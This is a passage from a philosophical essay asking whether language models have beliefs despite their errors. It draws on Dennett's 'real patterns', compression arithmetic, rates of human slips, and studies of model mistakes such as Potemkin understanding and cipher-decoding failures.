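The clinical cases support line 5 of the argument from human error, that leaks do not by themselves disqualify a system from having beliefs. They support only limited tolerance, because the clinician always gives up part of the description to keep the rest. Anyone who cites brain-damaged patients in defence of a language model should be willing to do the same. GPT-5, for example, called lines equal in altered illusions where they plainly weren't. A defender can still say that it knows about the Müller-Lyer illusion, but she should withdraw the claim that it knows how long the lines in a particular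 picture are. If a model's statement predicts only that the model will repeat it, she should also stop attributing the stated belief.

### Gaps with no healthy state behind them

I.G. could describe the whole square before her stroke. A language model that miscounts letters has usually never been able to count them, so it hasn't lost an ability. This difference might seem to undermine the comparison.

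On Schwitzgebel's view, how a state came about doesn't affect whether it is a belief. Beliefs "can arise in any old weird way", he writes, as long as they have the effects of beliefs. Human cases support him. Some people have been unable to recognise faces since birth, and others lose the ability after a stroke. We explain the two conditions differently, but nobody thinks that the first group have fewer beliefs about their friends because they could never recognise faces.

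A thought experiment leads to the same conclusion. Engineers can damage a model on purpose, as Hu did by switching off features in InternVL. Such a model was healthy beforehand. Suppose another model came out of training with exactly the same internal settings as the damaged one. The two would respond identically to every input, so it would be very odd to say that one believed something the other didn't.

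Kengo Miyazono, who also defends the view that delusions are beliefs, gives history a larger role. He argues that a delusion can be a belief that fails to perform its function, just as a diseased heart that can't pump is still a heart because its function is to pump. If so, we may be right to ascribe a belief to a patient even when her behaviour no longer supports it. The same might not hold for a model unless training had given its states a comparable function. But then Mrs T. would seem to still believe that McKinley was assassinated, provided that whatever produced her sentence was a remnant of the old belief. Since that seems wrong, the heart analogy is probably better for explaining a delusion than for deciding whether someone has a belief.

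History does matter as evidence. FD's doctor knows what she could do before the stroke and what most adults can do, so he can assume she has the usual beliefs and remove from the description any that tests show she lacks. Nobody has a description of a healthy language model to start from, so an interpreter has to build one by testing. Success in one area is also a less reliable sign of success in the next, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in a model. Smolin and Wilder have made a start by predicting some answers from others.

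Rose and colleagues found that people tend to treat a sincere assertion as nearly sufficient for belief. This habit is riskier with models than with people. A nurse who says that a patient is allergic to penicillin will usually also keep him off amoxicillin, since in people the assertion normally comes with the rest of the belief. A model learned to produce sentences first, so an interpreter has to find out separately how much of the rest of the belief it has.

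## How many errors a belief description can carry

Clinicians use their judgement to decide how much of a patient's belief description to keep. Dennett (1991) suggested a way to count the errors instead. In *Real Patterns*, he asked whether beliefs are real and began with an easier case, printed bars with some of the dots wrong.

### Bars with noise

Dennett's essay includes six frames of dots. A program drew each frame as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white to make five black bars, but got some of the dots wrong at random. The reprint in Bedau and Humphreys's anthology *Emergence* (2008) gives noise levels of 25 per cent for frame A, 10 for B, 25 for C, 1 for D, 33 for E and 50 for F. The bars are almost perfect in D and invisible in F, where a dot is as likely to be wrong as right.

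You can send someone an exact copy of a frame by saying whether each dot is black or white, which takes 900 bits. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) For frame D, it is much shorter to describe the bars and list the few dots that break the pattern. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett called a series random if nothing shorter than the full list will reproduce it. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data, including the exceptions, is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

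Listing the exceptions by number soon takes too many bits. Any number up to 900 takes ten bits, so listing the 90 or so wrong dots in frame B takes about 900 bits and the description saves nothing. A better code uses very short signals for dots that fit the pattern and longer ones for dots that don't. If a fraction *p* of the dots are wrong at random, the best code needs on average *p* log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − *p*)) bits per dot. The table leaves out the small, fixed number of bits needed to describe the bars.

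| Frame | Wrong dots | Bits if exceptions are listed by number | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 90 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 900 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

So the bars are a real pattern in every frame except F, but in E they save less than a tenth of the list.

Often we don't need an exact copy. Dennett pointed out that we may care only that a frame shows bars with 25 per cent noise, in which case frames A and C are the same. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* adds that noise has a very short description if one only has to reproduce its statistics, since anyone who wants to model coin tossing can toss a coin. But a belief description should have each of its errors counted, because someone dealing with another person wants to know what she will do next, and knowing what share of her actions are odd doesn't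 help much.

Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for a high error rate when he chooses his odds. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors, but his pattern takes much more work to apply. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he makes just as much money. Dennett thought that both patterns were real and that the choice between them depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort the bettor can put in.

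Dennett thought that people face the same choice when they describe each other. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that he will duck, but nobody could work this out by following the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles. Dennett wrote that we might be willing to put up with many errors to avoid so much work, but added that belief descriptions of people are in fact highly reliable.

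### What an error costs

The same is true of choices. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) explains that better predictions allow shorter records, because a record only has to contain what the prediction missed.

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two options, and a belief description predicts the choice correctly nine times out of ten. Recording a choice that fits the prediction takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. Recording one that doesn't takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. The average is 0.47 bits per choice, compared with 1 bit without a prediction. If the predictions are wrong 25 per cent of the time, the average is 0.81 bits, and if they are wrong half the time, it is 1 bit, the same as without the description.

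A description can tolerate more errors when there are more options. Eight equally likely options take 3 bits to record. If the description picks the right one nine times out of ten, the record needs the same 0.47 bits as before to mark which predictions failed, plus 2.8 bits in a tenth of cases to identify which of the other seven happened. The average is 0.75 bits, a saving of three quarters. Even a description that is wrong half the time saves a fifth of the record. So an error rate on a yes-or-no test makes a belief description look weaker than it may be in ordinary life, where people usually have many options.

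A belief description can also be useful without predicting exactly which action someone will take. Dennett remarked that an opponent who takes the intentional stance towards a chess player can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves. If she does this reliably, she needs 3.3 fewer bits of information to identify each move.

It also matters where the errors fall. In the earlier example of a choice between two options, if the description fails 8 per cent of the time and the failures are scattered at random, correcting them takes an average of 0.40 bits per choice. The same number of failures could instead all fall in a tenth of situations, where the description fails 80 per cent of the time. If the observer can recognise these situations in advance, she can add a clause saying that the person will usually do the opposite in them. Corrections then take 0.72 bits per choice in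 those situations and none elsewhere, which averages 0.07 bits. Scattered failures therefore take more than five times as many bits to correct.

Adding the clause makes the belief description longer. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) sets out the standard method of weighing this, which adds the length of the description to the number of bits needed to record the data once the description is given. If the clause took 100 bits to state, it would save that many after about 300 choices. A clause that covers only one strange afternoon never saves as many bits as it adds. The same is true of an elaborate defence of a failed prediction. In Dennett's example, an interpreter says that a woman didn't believe the gun was loaded because she thought the bullets were chocolates in foil, and that this fantasy occurred to her because of something else again. Each addition makes the description longer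 and rescues only one prediction.

Chat models make both predictable errors and errors that look scattered. A belief description can easily allow for miscounted letters, because an observer can tell when a question is about spelling. It can allow for GPT-4o's Stroop errors fairly easily too, because they depend on the length of the list. Qwen2-VL's errors are harder to allow for, since small rewordings of the question changed its accuracy on coloured words so much. Perhaps those errors also follow a rule, but an observer who doesn't know it has to treat them as scattered, just as Jones does with the order that Brown found.

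This arithmetic has two limits. It counts every error equally, so a model that recommends penicillin to an allergic patient once in a thousand cases scores better than one that often misspells a street name. It also measures how predictable a system is, and a system can be predictable even when the belief contributes nothing to the predictions. In the recognisable tenth of situations, the observer gets her predictions from the clause. If such clauses covered most of what a model does, the record would be short, but that would be no reason to say that the model had the belief.

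### Bennett's unity condition

Short descriptions are easy to find. The philosopher James McAllister notes that empirical data contain many patterns, and some of these have nothing to do with belief. A thermostat closes its switch whenever the temperature falls below 65 degrees. Dennett was willing to say that it wants the room at 65 degrees and thinks closing the switch will achieve this.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argued that intentional terms are legitimate only when they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He proposed this unity condition to avoid attributing beliefs to thermostats. An animal may run after food, swim to it, climb for it or kill it, in response to various smells, sounds and sights. Its physiology could explain each episode separately, but no physiological description would cover just these episodes. "It wants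 food and does what it thinks will get it" does cover them, and lets us predict, for example, that the animal will somehow go after a rabbit. Bennett contrasted this animal with a creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one movement cover everything the creature does, so there is nothing for talk of wants and thoughts to unify.

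In Dennett's terms, Bennett asked that a belief description be shorter than both the raw record and the best competing description. Describing a thermostat as having desires fails this test, because "It closes the switch below 65 degrees" predicts as much in fewer words.

Bennett's condition is useful for language models because some answers that look like knowledge may come from a single trigger. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5 called the lines equal both in the original illusions and in altered versions where the lines were unequal. Nearly all of those answers can be explained by the rule that GPT-5 answers "equal" whenever a picture looks like a famous illusion, much as the chemical explains what the tentacles do. The results of Smolin and Wilder fit the condition better, because no single trigger obviously links the differently framed questions that they tied to one degree of belief.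 Their success rate of 80 to 95 per cent for the strongest models means that recording each comparison takes between 0.72 and 0.29 bits, against 1 bit without the description. However, all the episodes they unified were answers to questions, whereas Bennett's animal also runs and climbs.

Researchers have begun to apply Dennett's idea of real patterns to language models. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of a debate about what language models can teach linguists, defends the view that grammar is a real pattern in both human minds and neural networks, and compares grammar to belief. People believe things they have never thought about, such as that the moon is not made of cheese. So it is unlikely that something in the head corresponds to each belief, but the concept of belief still helps us predict what people do.

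Bennett also explained why a believer has to be able to make mistakes. He imagined an animal that snaps at flies and now and then catches a bit of bark that the wind has blown past. We could say that it always thinks it is catching a fly and is sometimes wrong, or that it thinks it is catching something small and dark and is never wrong. Bennett chose between these descriptions by looking at what else the animal does. If it has other ways of catching flies and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it wants flies, and it was wrong about the bark. He added that if something could be neither wrong nor ignorant, "it believes that" would mean no more than "it is true that".

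Some errors are what a belief description would predict, so they don't count against it. For example, a chat model may name as prime minister someone who left office after its training ended. The answer is wrong, but anyone who knows when the training ended will expect it. A measure of how often a belief description fails to predict what the model does should leave such errors out, but most published error rates include them.

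### How often people slip

Garnham, Shillcock and colleagues, in *Slips of the tongue in the London-Lund corpus of spontaneous conversation*, found 191 slips of the tongue in transcripts of 34 conversations between educated British speakers. In 86 of these the speaker got a whole word wrong, as when someone said "American" and corrected it to "Australian". Each transcript had more than 5,000 words, so they found at most about 1.1 slips per thousand words. They thought they had missed some, because they worked without the recordings and left out anything that might have been a change of plan.

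Alderete (2022), in *Cross-Linguistic Trends in Speech Errors*, found a far higher rate of slips. Trained listeners went through about 32 hours of unscripted Cantonese podcasts, and the project accepted 2,502 of the slips they reported. That is one slip every 46 seconds, or nearly nine per thousand words if people speak 150 words a minute. The eightfold gap probably has more to do with method than with language, since these listeners had the audio and a month of training. Alderete warns that method can change the results greatly. Swaps of two sounds make up less than 1% of slips in some studies and more than a third in others.

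In 2007 Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated that students speak about 16,000 words a day. Someone who talks that much makes 18 to 140 slips of the tongue a day, depending on which estimate of the slip rate is right, but her friends don't doubt that she means what she says.

Slips also follow rules. People usually get a single sound wrong, replace consonants with consonants and vowels with vowels, and choose a sound similar to the one they wanted. An observer can therefore guess roughly what a slip will be like without knowing when it will come. At Alderete's rate, recording which words contain slips takes about 0.07 bits a word. Recording the failures of a system that fails 8 per cent of the time overall, but only within a recognisable tenth of situations, takes about the same number of bits per situation. Confining errors to such situations therefore lets a system make about nine times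 as many of them without lengthening the record.

The error rate also depends on how hard the situation is. *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words* reports an experiment in which 55 people said word pairs chosen to trip them up. They made an error or failed to respond about 7 per cent of the time. All 37 spoonerisms, in which people swapped sounds between words, came from 18 of the 64 pairs. A test designed to elicit errors is therefore a poor guide to how often people make them in everyday speech, and researchers often design tests for language models the same way.

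Participants in Reason's diary study recorded just under one slip in everyday actions per person per day. When psychologists repeated the study with 189 people, the volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 slips in a week, about the same rate. *Individual differences in frequency and impact of daily memory lapses* reports that 2,018 adults aged 25 to 91 noted a memory lapse on about 40 per cent of days.

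Diaries miss the errors people don't notice, and keeping one may change what people do. In *Everyday memory failures across adulthood*, all but six participants thought that keeping a diary had either reduced their memory failures or made no difference. People who keep these diaries also don't count the actions that went right. One slip a day is very few if a person does thousands of things, but without the total number of actions, we can't compare it with a model's test score.

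### Asking the same question twice

Repeating a question avoids the problem of the missing total, because every pair of answers either matches or doesn't. People change their answers more often than one might expect. In an experiment John Hey and Chris Orme published in 1994, 80 people made the same 100 choices between pairs of gambles on two occasions, and about a quarter of the choices changed. Colin Camerer had found a reversal rate of 32 per cent in 1989.

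If each person has a settled preference and departs from it at random with probability *e*, her two answers will differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). A reversal rate of a quarter implies that *e* is about 15 per cent. Recording her choices then takes about 0.6 bits each if we know her preference, only 40 per cent less than the one bit needed without it. Nobody concludes from this that these people don't want money. The gambles were often close in value, and people rarely reverse themselves when one is plainly better, so most reversals occur where an observer would expect them.

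For language models, the results depend on what counts as the same answer. A model can answer the same request in different words even when developers switch off the random element in how it chooses its next token. In September 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times to a large open model from Alibaba's Qwen family with this setting, and got 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and eight said New York City. He traced the difference to the servers, which process several users' requests together and round their sums slightly differently depending on how many requests there are. When he rewrote the software to prevent this, all thousand answers were the same.

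Nobody could have predicted from the model's beliefs which answer a user would get, because that depended on how busy the server was. But Queens is in New York City, so every answer expressed the same belief about where Feynman was born. Comparing answers word for word would greatly exaggerate how often a model's beliefs change.

Sometimes the content changes too. In a study revised in 2025, Berk Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks with randomness turned off. Accuracy on the same task varied by as much as 15 per cent between runs. Also in 2025, Lennart Meincke and colleagues asked two OpenAI models 198 graduate-level science questions a hundred times each. The models' scores depended heavily on whether they had to answer a question correctly every time or only most of the time.

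These models are now old, and newer ones are much more accurate, but their consistency may not have improved as much. In early 2026 Stephan Rabanser and colleagues reported that recent gains in the capability of AI agents had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes getting the same result on repeated runs.

The 15 per cent from the gambles and the 15 per cent from Atil's tasks aren't comparable, because an exam question has a right answer and a gamble doesn't. The gamblers may also have remembered their earlier choices and tried to be consistent, whereas a model that gets a question in a new chat normally has no record of its first answer. Asking it again is like asking a person whose memory of the first time has been wiped. Few people would answer hard science questions consistently under those conditions, because they would guess afresh whenever they didn't know. A model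 that gets a question right 60 times in a hundred is better described as unsure than as knowing the answer. Its changing answers are a problem for that description only if it claims to be certain each time.

People and models also differ in how much the context of a question affects their answers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that describing a language model in terms of beliefs is often useful, but can be much harder than describing a person or an animal this way. One reason is that what a model seems to believe changes easily with context. Another is that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Studies that repeat a question in fresh chats miss these effects, so they probably underestimate how much answers vary in use. A person's opinions also shift with the company she is in, but her beliefs about her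 own name or address rarely do.

### Many copies and public failures

Some people reply that models only seem to make more bizarre errors than people, because users publish a chat model's strangest answers, while human slips, such as putting the milk in the cupboard, are rarely publicised. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If one answer in a million contained a bizarre error, there would be 2,500 such errors a day, and a handful of screenshots would be enough to give the model a reputation for them.

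The reply is right that screenshots of failures don't give an error rate, because they leave out the number of successes. The same model could look hopeless or nearly perfect depending on who collected the examples. But publicity can also hide errors. Users notice a miscounted letter because they can count, but they may never notice a wrong date in a fluent paragraph about a war they know little about. Developers also tend to fix the failures that become famous, so a model may count the letters in "strawberry" correctly and still miscount those in a less publicized word.

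The number of users also cannot explain an error rate measured on a fixed set of questions. GPT-4o would have made the same mistakes in Fu and colleagues' letter-counting test if it had only ever had one user. Anyone who wants to excuse those mistakes has to argue that the questions were unfair, or that an observer can cover the mistakes with an exception in the belief description.

Scale makes it easier to list a language model's errors as exceptions in a belief description. People's lapses are mostly their own. If a few of Dennett's thousand mathematicians get seven times five wrong, learning why one of them did so tells us nothing about the next. Copies of a model share the same network, so what causes an error in one copy will usually cause it in the others in the same context. A thousand complaints may therefore come from a single flaw, which one clause can cover. The 100 bits needed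 to state that clause hardly matter when people can use it in millions of conversations, whereas what friends learn about an absent-minded man's habits helps only them.

Only people who know the clause benefit from it. Engineers who have found that the medical adviser overlooks an allergy only when a table's columns are in an unusual order can predict nearly every failure, so the leak barely affects their predictions. A doctor who hasn't heard about the columns sees a model that is usually right but occasionally recommends the wrong drug for no reason she can see. To her, the errors look as scattered as the wrong dots in frame B. Doctors in other hospitals will run into them too, because every copy of the model has the same flaw.

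## Which mistakes humans and models share

A doctor who doesn't know about the table's columns will probably call the model's mistakes arbitrary. She could mean that no belief or desire we could plausibly ascribe to the model would lead it to recommend the drug, or that nobody can predict the mistakes, however much they know about the model. The engineers who know about the columns would agree that no such belief or desire explains the mistakes, but not that they are unpredictable.

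In humans too, whether someone has a good reason for what they do is separate from whether others can predict it. I.G., the patient with neglect, had no reason to leave out the buildings on her left, but anyone who knew about her condition could predict that she would. Someone choosing between two gambles of nearly equal value has a good reason for either choice, but nobody can predict which one they will pick.

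The complaint that models' errors are more arbitrary than ours therefore needs two checks. The first is whether people make the same errors as models, which matters if Stich is right that we forgive the errors we can imagine making. The second is whether anyone can foresee the errors that only models make, which matters if Dennett is right that prediction is what counts.

### Errors that people and models both make

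In the DRM task, a standard memory experiment named after James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". Later, many of them confidently remember the word "sleep", which wasn't on the list. Roediger and McDermott reported in 1995 that students wrote down the missing word for 40 per cent of the lists in one experiment and 55 per cent in another. The usual explanation is that each word brings related words to mind, and people later mistake one of these for a word on the list.

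Grzankowski and colleagues see a parallel with language models that make up facts that fit the topic, but they don't say how often models do this. The parallel is loose, because a model that has just received a list can copy it from its input. Facts from training are a better comparison, because the model no longer has the original text and has to reconstruct them.

The evidence is better for logical reasoning, where whether people believe a conclusion influences whether they accept the argument for it. Many people accept that if all students read, and some readers write essays, then some students write essays. This doesn't follow, and people are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form when it concludes that some students are professors. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave newly written problems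 to people and to five models from Google and OpenAI. On arguments like these, the people and all the models did better when logic and common belief pointed to the same answer.

The researchers also used a version of Wason's card puzzle, which people find easier when the rule is realistic, such as "anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21". Three of the five models clearly did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, and the other two probably did. Among the human participants, only the slowest 15 per cent, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, did better than chance on the realistic rules.

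Even among arguments of the same type, the models tended to fail on those that people got wrong more often, and they were less confident about problems that took people longer. But people and models made different mistakes on the cards. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions. The models did this less often and more often picked a card the rule doesn't apply to. Part of this difference shrank when the researchers scored the models' answers in another way.

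Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models may have copied human errors from their training text. Or people and models may both have learned that believable conclusions are usually true, which is useful outside logic tests. If the models copied the errors, the resemblance is weak evidence about whether they reason as we do, but an observer can still use it to predict the models' mistakes from her own.

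The resemblance is weaker for sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one asks what it compares. Linguists call these Escher sentences. Cong and Rayz, in *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rate such sentences and compared its ratings with those from an earlier study of people. Both the model and people rated ordinary comparisons highest, then sentences like "More Brazilians made sandwiches than the Americans did", then the same sentences with "the American" instead of "the Americans". But the model hardly distinguished the first two types. Its averages on a seven-point scale were 5.55, 5.50 and 5.10, while the human averages were roughly 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5.

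Cong and Rayz also asked the model and 24 people to say who had made fewer sandwiches. After "than the Americans did", people chose "the Americans" 91 per cent of the time and the model 89 per cent. These rates are close, but copying the nearest phrase would also give "the Americans". The researchers then measured the probability that several open models gave the word "did". It was higher in this type of Escher sentence than in any other type tested, including the ordinary comparison, which people prefer. The two tests used different models, so the conflicting results may come from the models, the method or both.

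Psychologists devised all these tests to catch human errors. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, warn that such tests can make models seem more human than they are. A question often has only one right answer, so a model that answers correctly will agree with people. A test built around human mistakes may also miss mistakes that only models make.

### Errors that newer models stopped making

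When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say "two", though they know that the Ark was Noah's. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, used 50 questions with such false assumptions, including one that puts Barcelona's Sagrada Família in Madrid and asks who designed it. They also used 150 sums with a tempting wrong answer. One asks when a cave was half full of bats if the colony doubles every day and fills the cave in 60 days. The answer is 59 days, but most people think of 30 first.

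The researchers gave these tasks to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4 and to 500 people, 45 of whom they excluded for using outside help. When a model missed a false assumption, they reset the model and asked about the fact directly, such as where the Sagrada Família is. They counted the error as human-like only if the model knew the answer. These errors were therefore not due to ignorance, and a description of what the model knew would not have been enough to predict them.

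The smallest models mostly gave nonsensical or unrelated answers. The most advanced version of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 80 per cent of the sums, compared with 55 per cent for people, and missed the false assumption in 72 per cent of the trick questions, compared with 64 per cent for people. ChatGPT-4 got about 95 per cent of the sums and 88 per cent of the trick questions right, while people got 38 and 26 per cent right. Writing out its reasoning explains only a little of this success, because ChatGPT-4 still got 88 per cent of the sums right when told to give only a short answer.

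Hagendorff and colleagues thought that the newer models might have been trained on many similar sums. Their tests show that similar examples can help a lot. GPT-3 went from 2 to 92 per cent correct on one type of sum after it was given two worked examples. They thought that training on similar examples was a less likely explanation for the trick questions, which vary much more.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a failure such as the Moses illusion doesn't show that a model can't reason, since people fail in the same way. That is correct, but it is now a weaker defence of models. Better models have largely stopped making this mistake, so their critics now cite mistakes that people don't make.

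### The surgeon who is the boy's father

In an old riddle, a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. At the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The riddle asks how this is possible, and the traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues describe how language models still give this answer when someone changes the story to say that the mother has died or to stress that the surgeon is a man.

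They explain this much like the Moses illusion, saying that the question calls up a learned answer too quickly. They admit that people may be less easily fooled by the riddle. But their explanation concerns how the error arises, and errors that arise in the same way can differ greatly in how much they damage a belief description. The Moses question replaces one biblical name with another, and the speaker's meaning is still clear. A listener who says "two" has answered the question the speaker probably had in mind. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that conversation would be slow if people checked every word for mistakes.

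One could defend the model's answer to the altered riddle in a similar way. Someone who hears a friend get a detail of a famous riddle wrong might answer the original version, which would make the model's answer reasonable, and a belief description would cover it. But a person would usually mention the mistake, and she would change her answer if the friend said the detail was deliberate. If the text emphasizes that the surgeon is a man, "his mother" no longer answers any plausible version of the question. A model that still gives that answer has probably not used that part of the text.

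GPT-5 did very well on the familiar optical illusions but failed in the same way on the altered ones. Although GPT-5 has since been superseded, this result is much more recent than those for the riddle or the Moses question. It suggests that removing the human-like errors did not remove this one.

No reason explains the answer "his mother" to an altered riddle, but an observer can predict it with the same rule that covers GPT-5's answers about illusions. The rule is that a question that closely resembles a famous one will probably get the famous answer. Anyone who recognises the famous question can apply it.

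### Explaining a rhyme scheme and failing to use it

A mistake is harder to foresee when nothing in the question suggests it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give the example of GPT-4o, which correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised the mistake. The researchers named such failures after Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades.

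Their argument starts with why exams work for people. An exam contains only a few of the questions a teacher could ask about a concept, but people tend to misunderstand a concept in a small number of consistent ways. For example, a student who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A teacher can therefore choose a few questions so that nobody with one of the usual misunderstandings could answer them all correctly.

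The formal version treats a way of understanding a concept as a function *f* that labels each possible example as valid or invalid. The correct function is *f*\*, and the set *F*<sub>h</sub> contains all functions that people might have, including mistaken ones. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that only *f*\*, among the functions in *F*<sub>h</sub>, answers entirely correctly. A person who passes a keystone therefore understands the concept. A model may have a function outside *F*<sub>h</sub> that agrees with *f*\* on the keystone but is wrong elsewhere, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding. They conclude that human exams are valid for models if models can misunderstand a concept in only the ways people can.

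That condition guarantees that the exam is valid, but it is stricter than necessary. The exam is also valid if models have misunderstandings that no human has, as long as they all lead to a wrong answer on the keystone. A teacher who knew how models go wrong could add questions to catch those misunderstandings.

To find out how common the problem is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce new examples and edit existing ones. The models failed 40 per cent of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. They misjudged about 28 per cent of the examples, which the paper reports as 55 per cent because it uses a scale where 100 per cent means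 guessing.

Dennett, following Chaitin, measures a description by how much it shortens the record of the data. If "it understands the concept" predicts yes-or-no answers correctly 72 per cent of the time, and the failures are scattered, recording each answer takes 0.85 bits instead of one, which is a poor result for a belief description.

But it isn't clear how much better people would do. Mancoridis and colleagues looked at examples of the failures and judged that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make them, but the paper's main results include no human scores. Some of the questions asked whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias, and people who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well disagree about whether a post shows it. Teachers also know students who can recite a definition but can't apply it. The researchers took account of this by requiring a model to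 judge several examples correctly, as well as give the definition, before they counted it as passing. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on later questions, which is better evidence for the researchers' view than failures after a correct definition alone.

The failed rhyme is also less strange than it seems. A model normally can't change a word it has already written. Someone who had to complete a poem aloud without pausing might choose a word that doesn't rhyme and notice straight away. We would say she understood rhyme but had made a slip.

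The researchers also tested for a more damaging fault, self-contradiction. They asked models to produce either an example of a concept or something that wasn't an example, then asked the same model in a new query which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, but OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, both trained to reason at length before answering, did so only about 2 per cent of the time. Yet R1 did no better than most of the others at applying its definitions. A model that agrees with itself but is often wrong may have a stable misunderstanding, like the student with the wrong haiku, which an interpreter can describe as a false belief about the concept. GPT-4o's answers are harder to describe because no single belief about the concept fits them.

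In a third test, the models wrote questions, answered them and graded their own answers. The paper treats the rate of disagreement as a lower bound on the rate of misunderstanding. But a disagreement may also come from an arithmetic slip or careless grading, so the test doesn't isolate misunderstanding of concepts.

All seven models in the main test date from 2024 or early 2025. Hagendorff's results show that a failure common in one generation of models may be rare in the next, so current models may make these mistakes far less often than the test found.

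### Predicting errors from the training

Many of the strange errors language models make look less arbitrary once you consider how the models are trained. GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on decoding messages in which every letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 got 51 per cent of the messages right when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it got 97 per cent right when the answer was probable and 53 per cent when it was improbable. The way text is split into tokens doesn't explain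 these differences, since GPT-4 could spell 99.9 per cent of a sample of single-token words.

The researchers explain the effect with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the question is proportional to *P*(question | answer) × *P*(answer), or how well the answer fits the question times how likely the answer was to begin with. If only one answer fits, its initial likelihood doesn't matter. But a model never learns the cipher perfectly, so several answers seem to fit to some degree. Suppose a message ends "a bridge of their owl", and the model gives the letters of "owl" a fit of 0.9 and those of "own" a fit of 0.1, but "own" is 100 times more likely to follow those words. Then "own" scores 0.1 × 100 = 10 and "owl" scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the model will very likely write "own". If it had learned the cipher well enough to give "own" a fit of only 0.0001, "owl" would win by about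 100 to one.

The visual system may combine measurements and expectations in a similar way, and McCoy and colleagues expect that people would also write "own". In an experiment that Edward Gibson and colleagues published in 2013, people often read a sentence in which a mother "gave the candle the daughter" as if the daughter had received the candle. But McCoy and colleagues think that people could follow the cipher letter by letter and mostly ignore how likely the sentence was. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test any people.

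A model trained to reason still showed the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview decoded 92 per cent of the messages with the most likely answers and 47 per cent of those with the least likely. It was much better than earlier models at unusual versions of common tasks. For example, it could make an acronym from the second letters of a list of words as accurately as from the first letters, but it used far more tokens. This resembles the Stroop effect, in which people usually name the right ink colour but take longer when the word spells a different colour.

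So the researchers could predict these errors from how the models were trained, without first searching the models for failures. An observer can apply much the same test by asking whether the right answer is something people often write.

GPT-4 decodes ciphers better when the answer is a likely sentence, which supports the design stance more than the intentional stance. If we say that GPT-4 knows the cipher and wants to decode the message, we will expect it to do equally well on likely and unlikely sentences, because a sentence being common on the internet is no reason to give it as the answer when the letters spell another. We can predict the difference from how the model learned, just as we predict what an alarm clock will do from how it was built.

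The same facts about training sometimes support an intentional description. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99 per cent of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23 per cent of the least mentioned. Dennett's method predicts this, because it starts from the beliefs a system ought to have given its history, and we don't expect a reader to know facts she has hardly ever come across. The cipher errors could also count as reasonable guesses by someone unsure of the code, but only if GPT-4 was unsure of a procedure it could explain, and we would then expect it to be less confident when the message was strange.

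Other effects of wording have no such interpretation. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46 per cent of the time when they were written as digits, but only 17 per cent when they were written as words in alternating capitals, like "tWo". It also got better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 when the researchers began the prompt with a sentence telling it only to return an answer based on an input. The training account predicts that wording will matter, but not that this particular sentence will help. Such errors remain partly arbitrary in both senses, at least until someone finds a rule for them.

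### How finely to divide an ability

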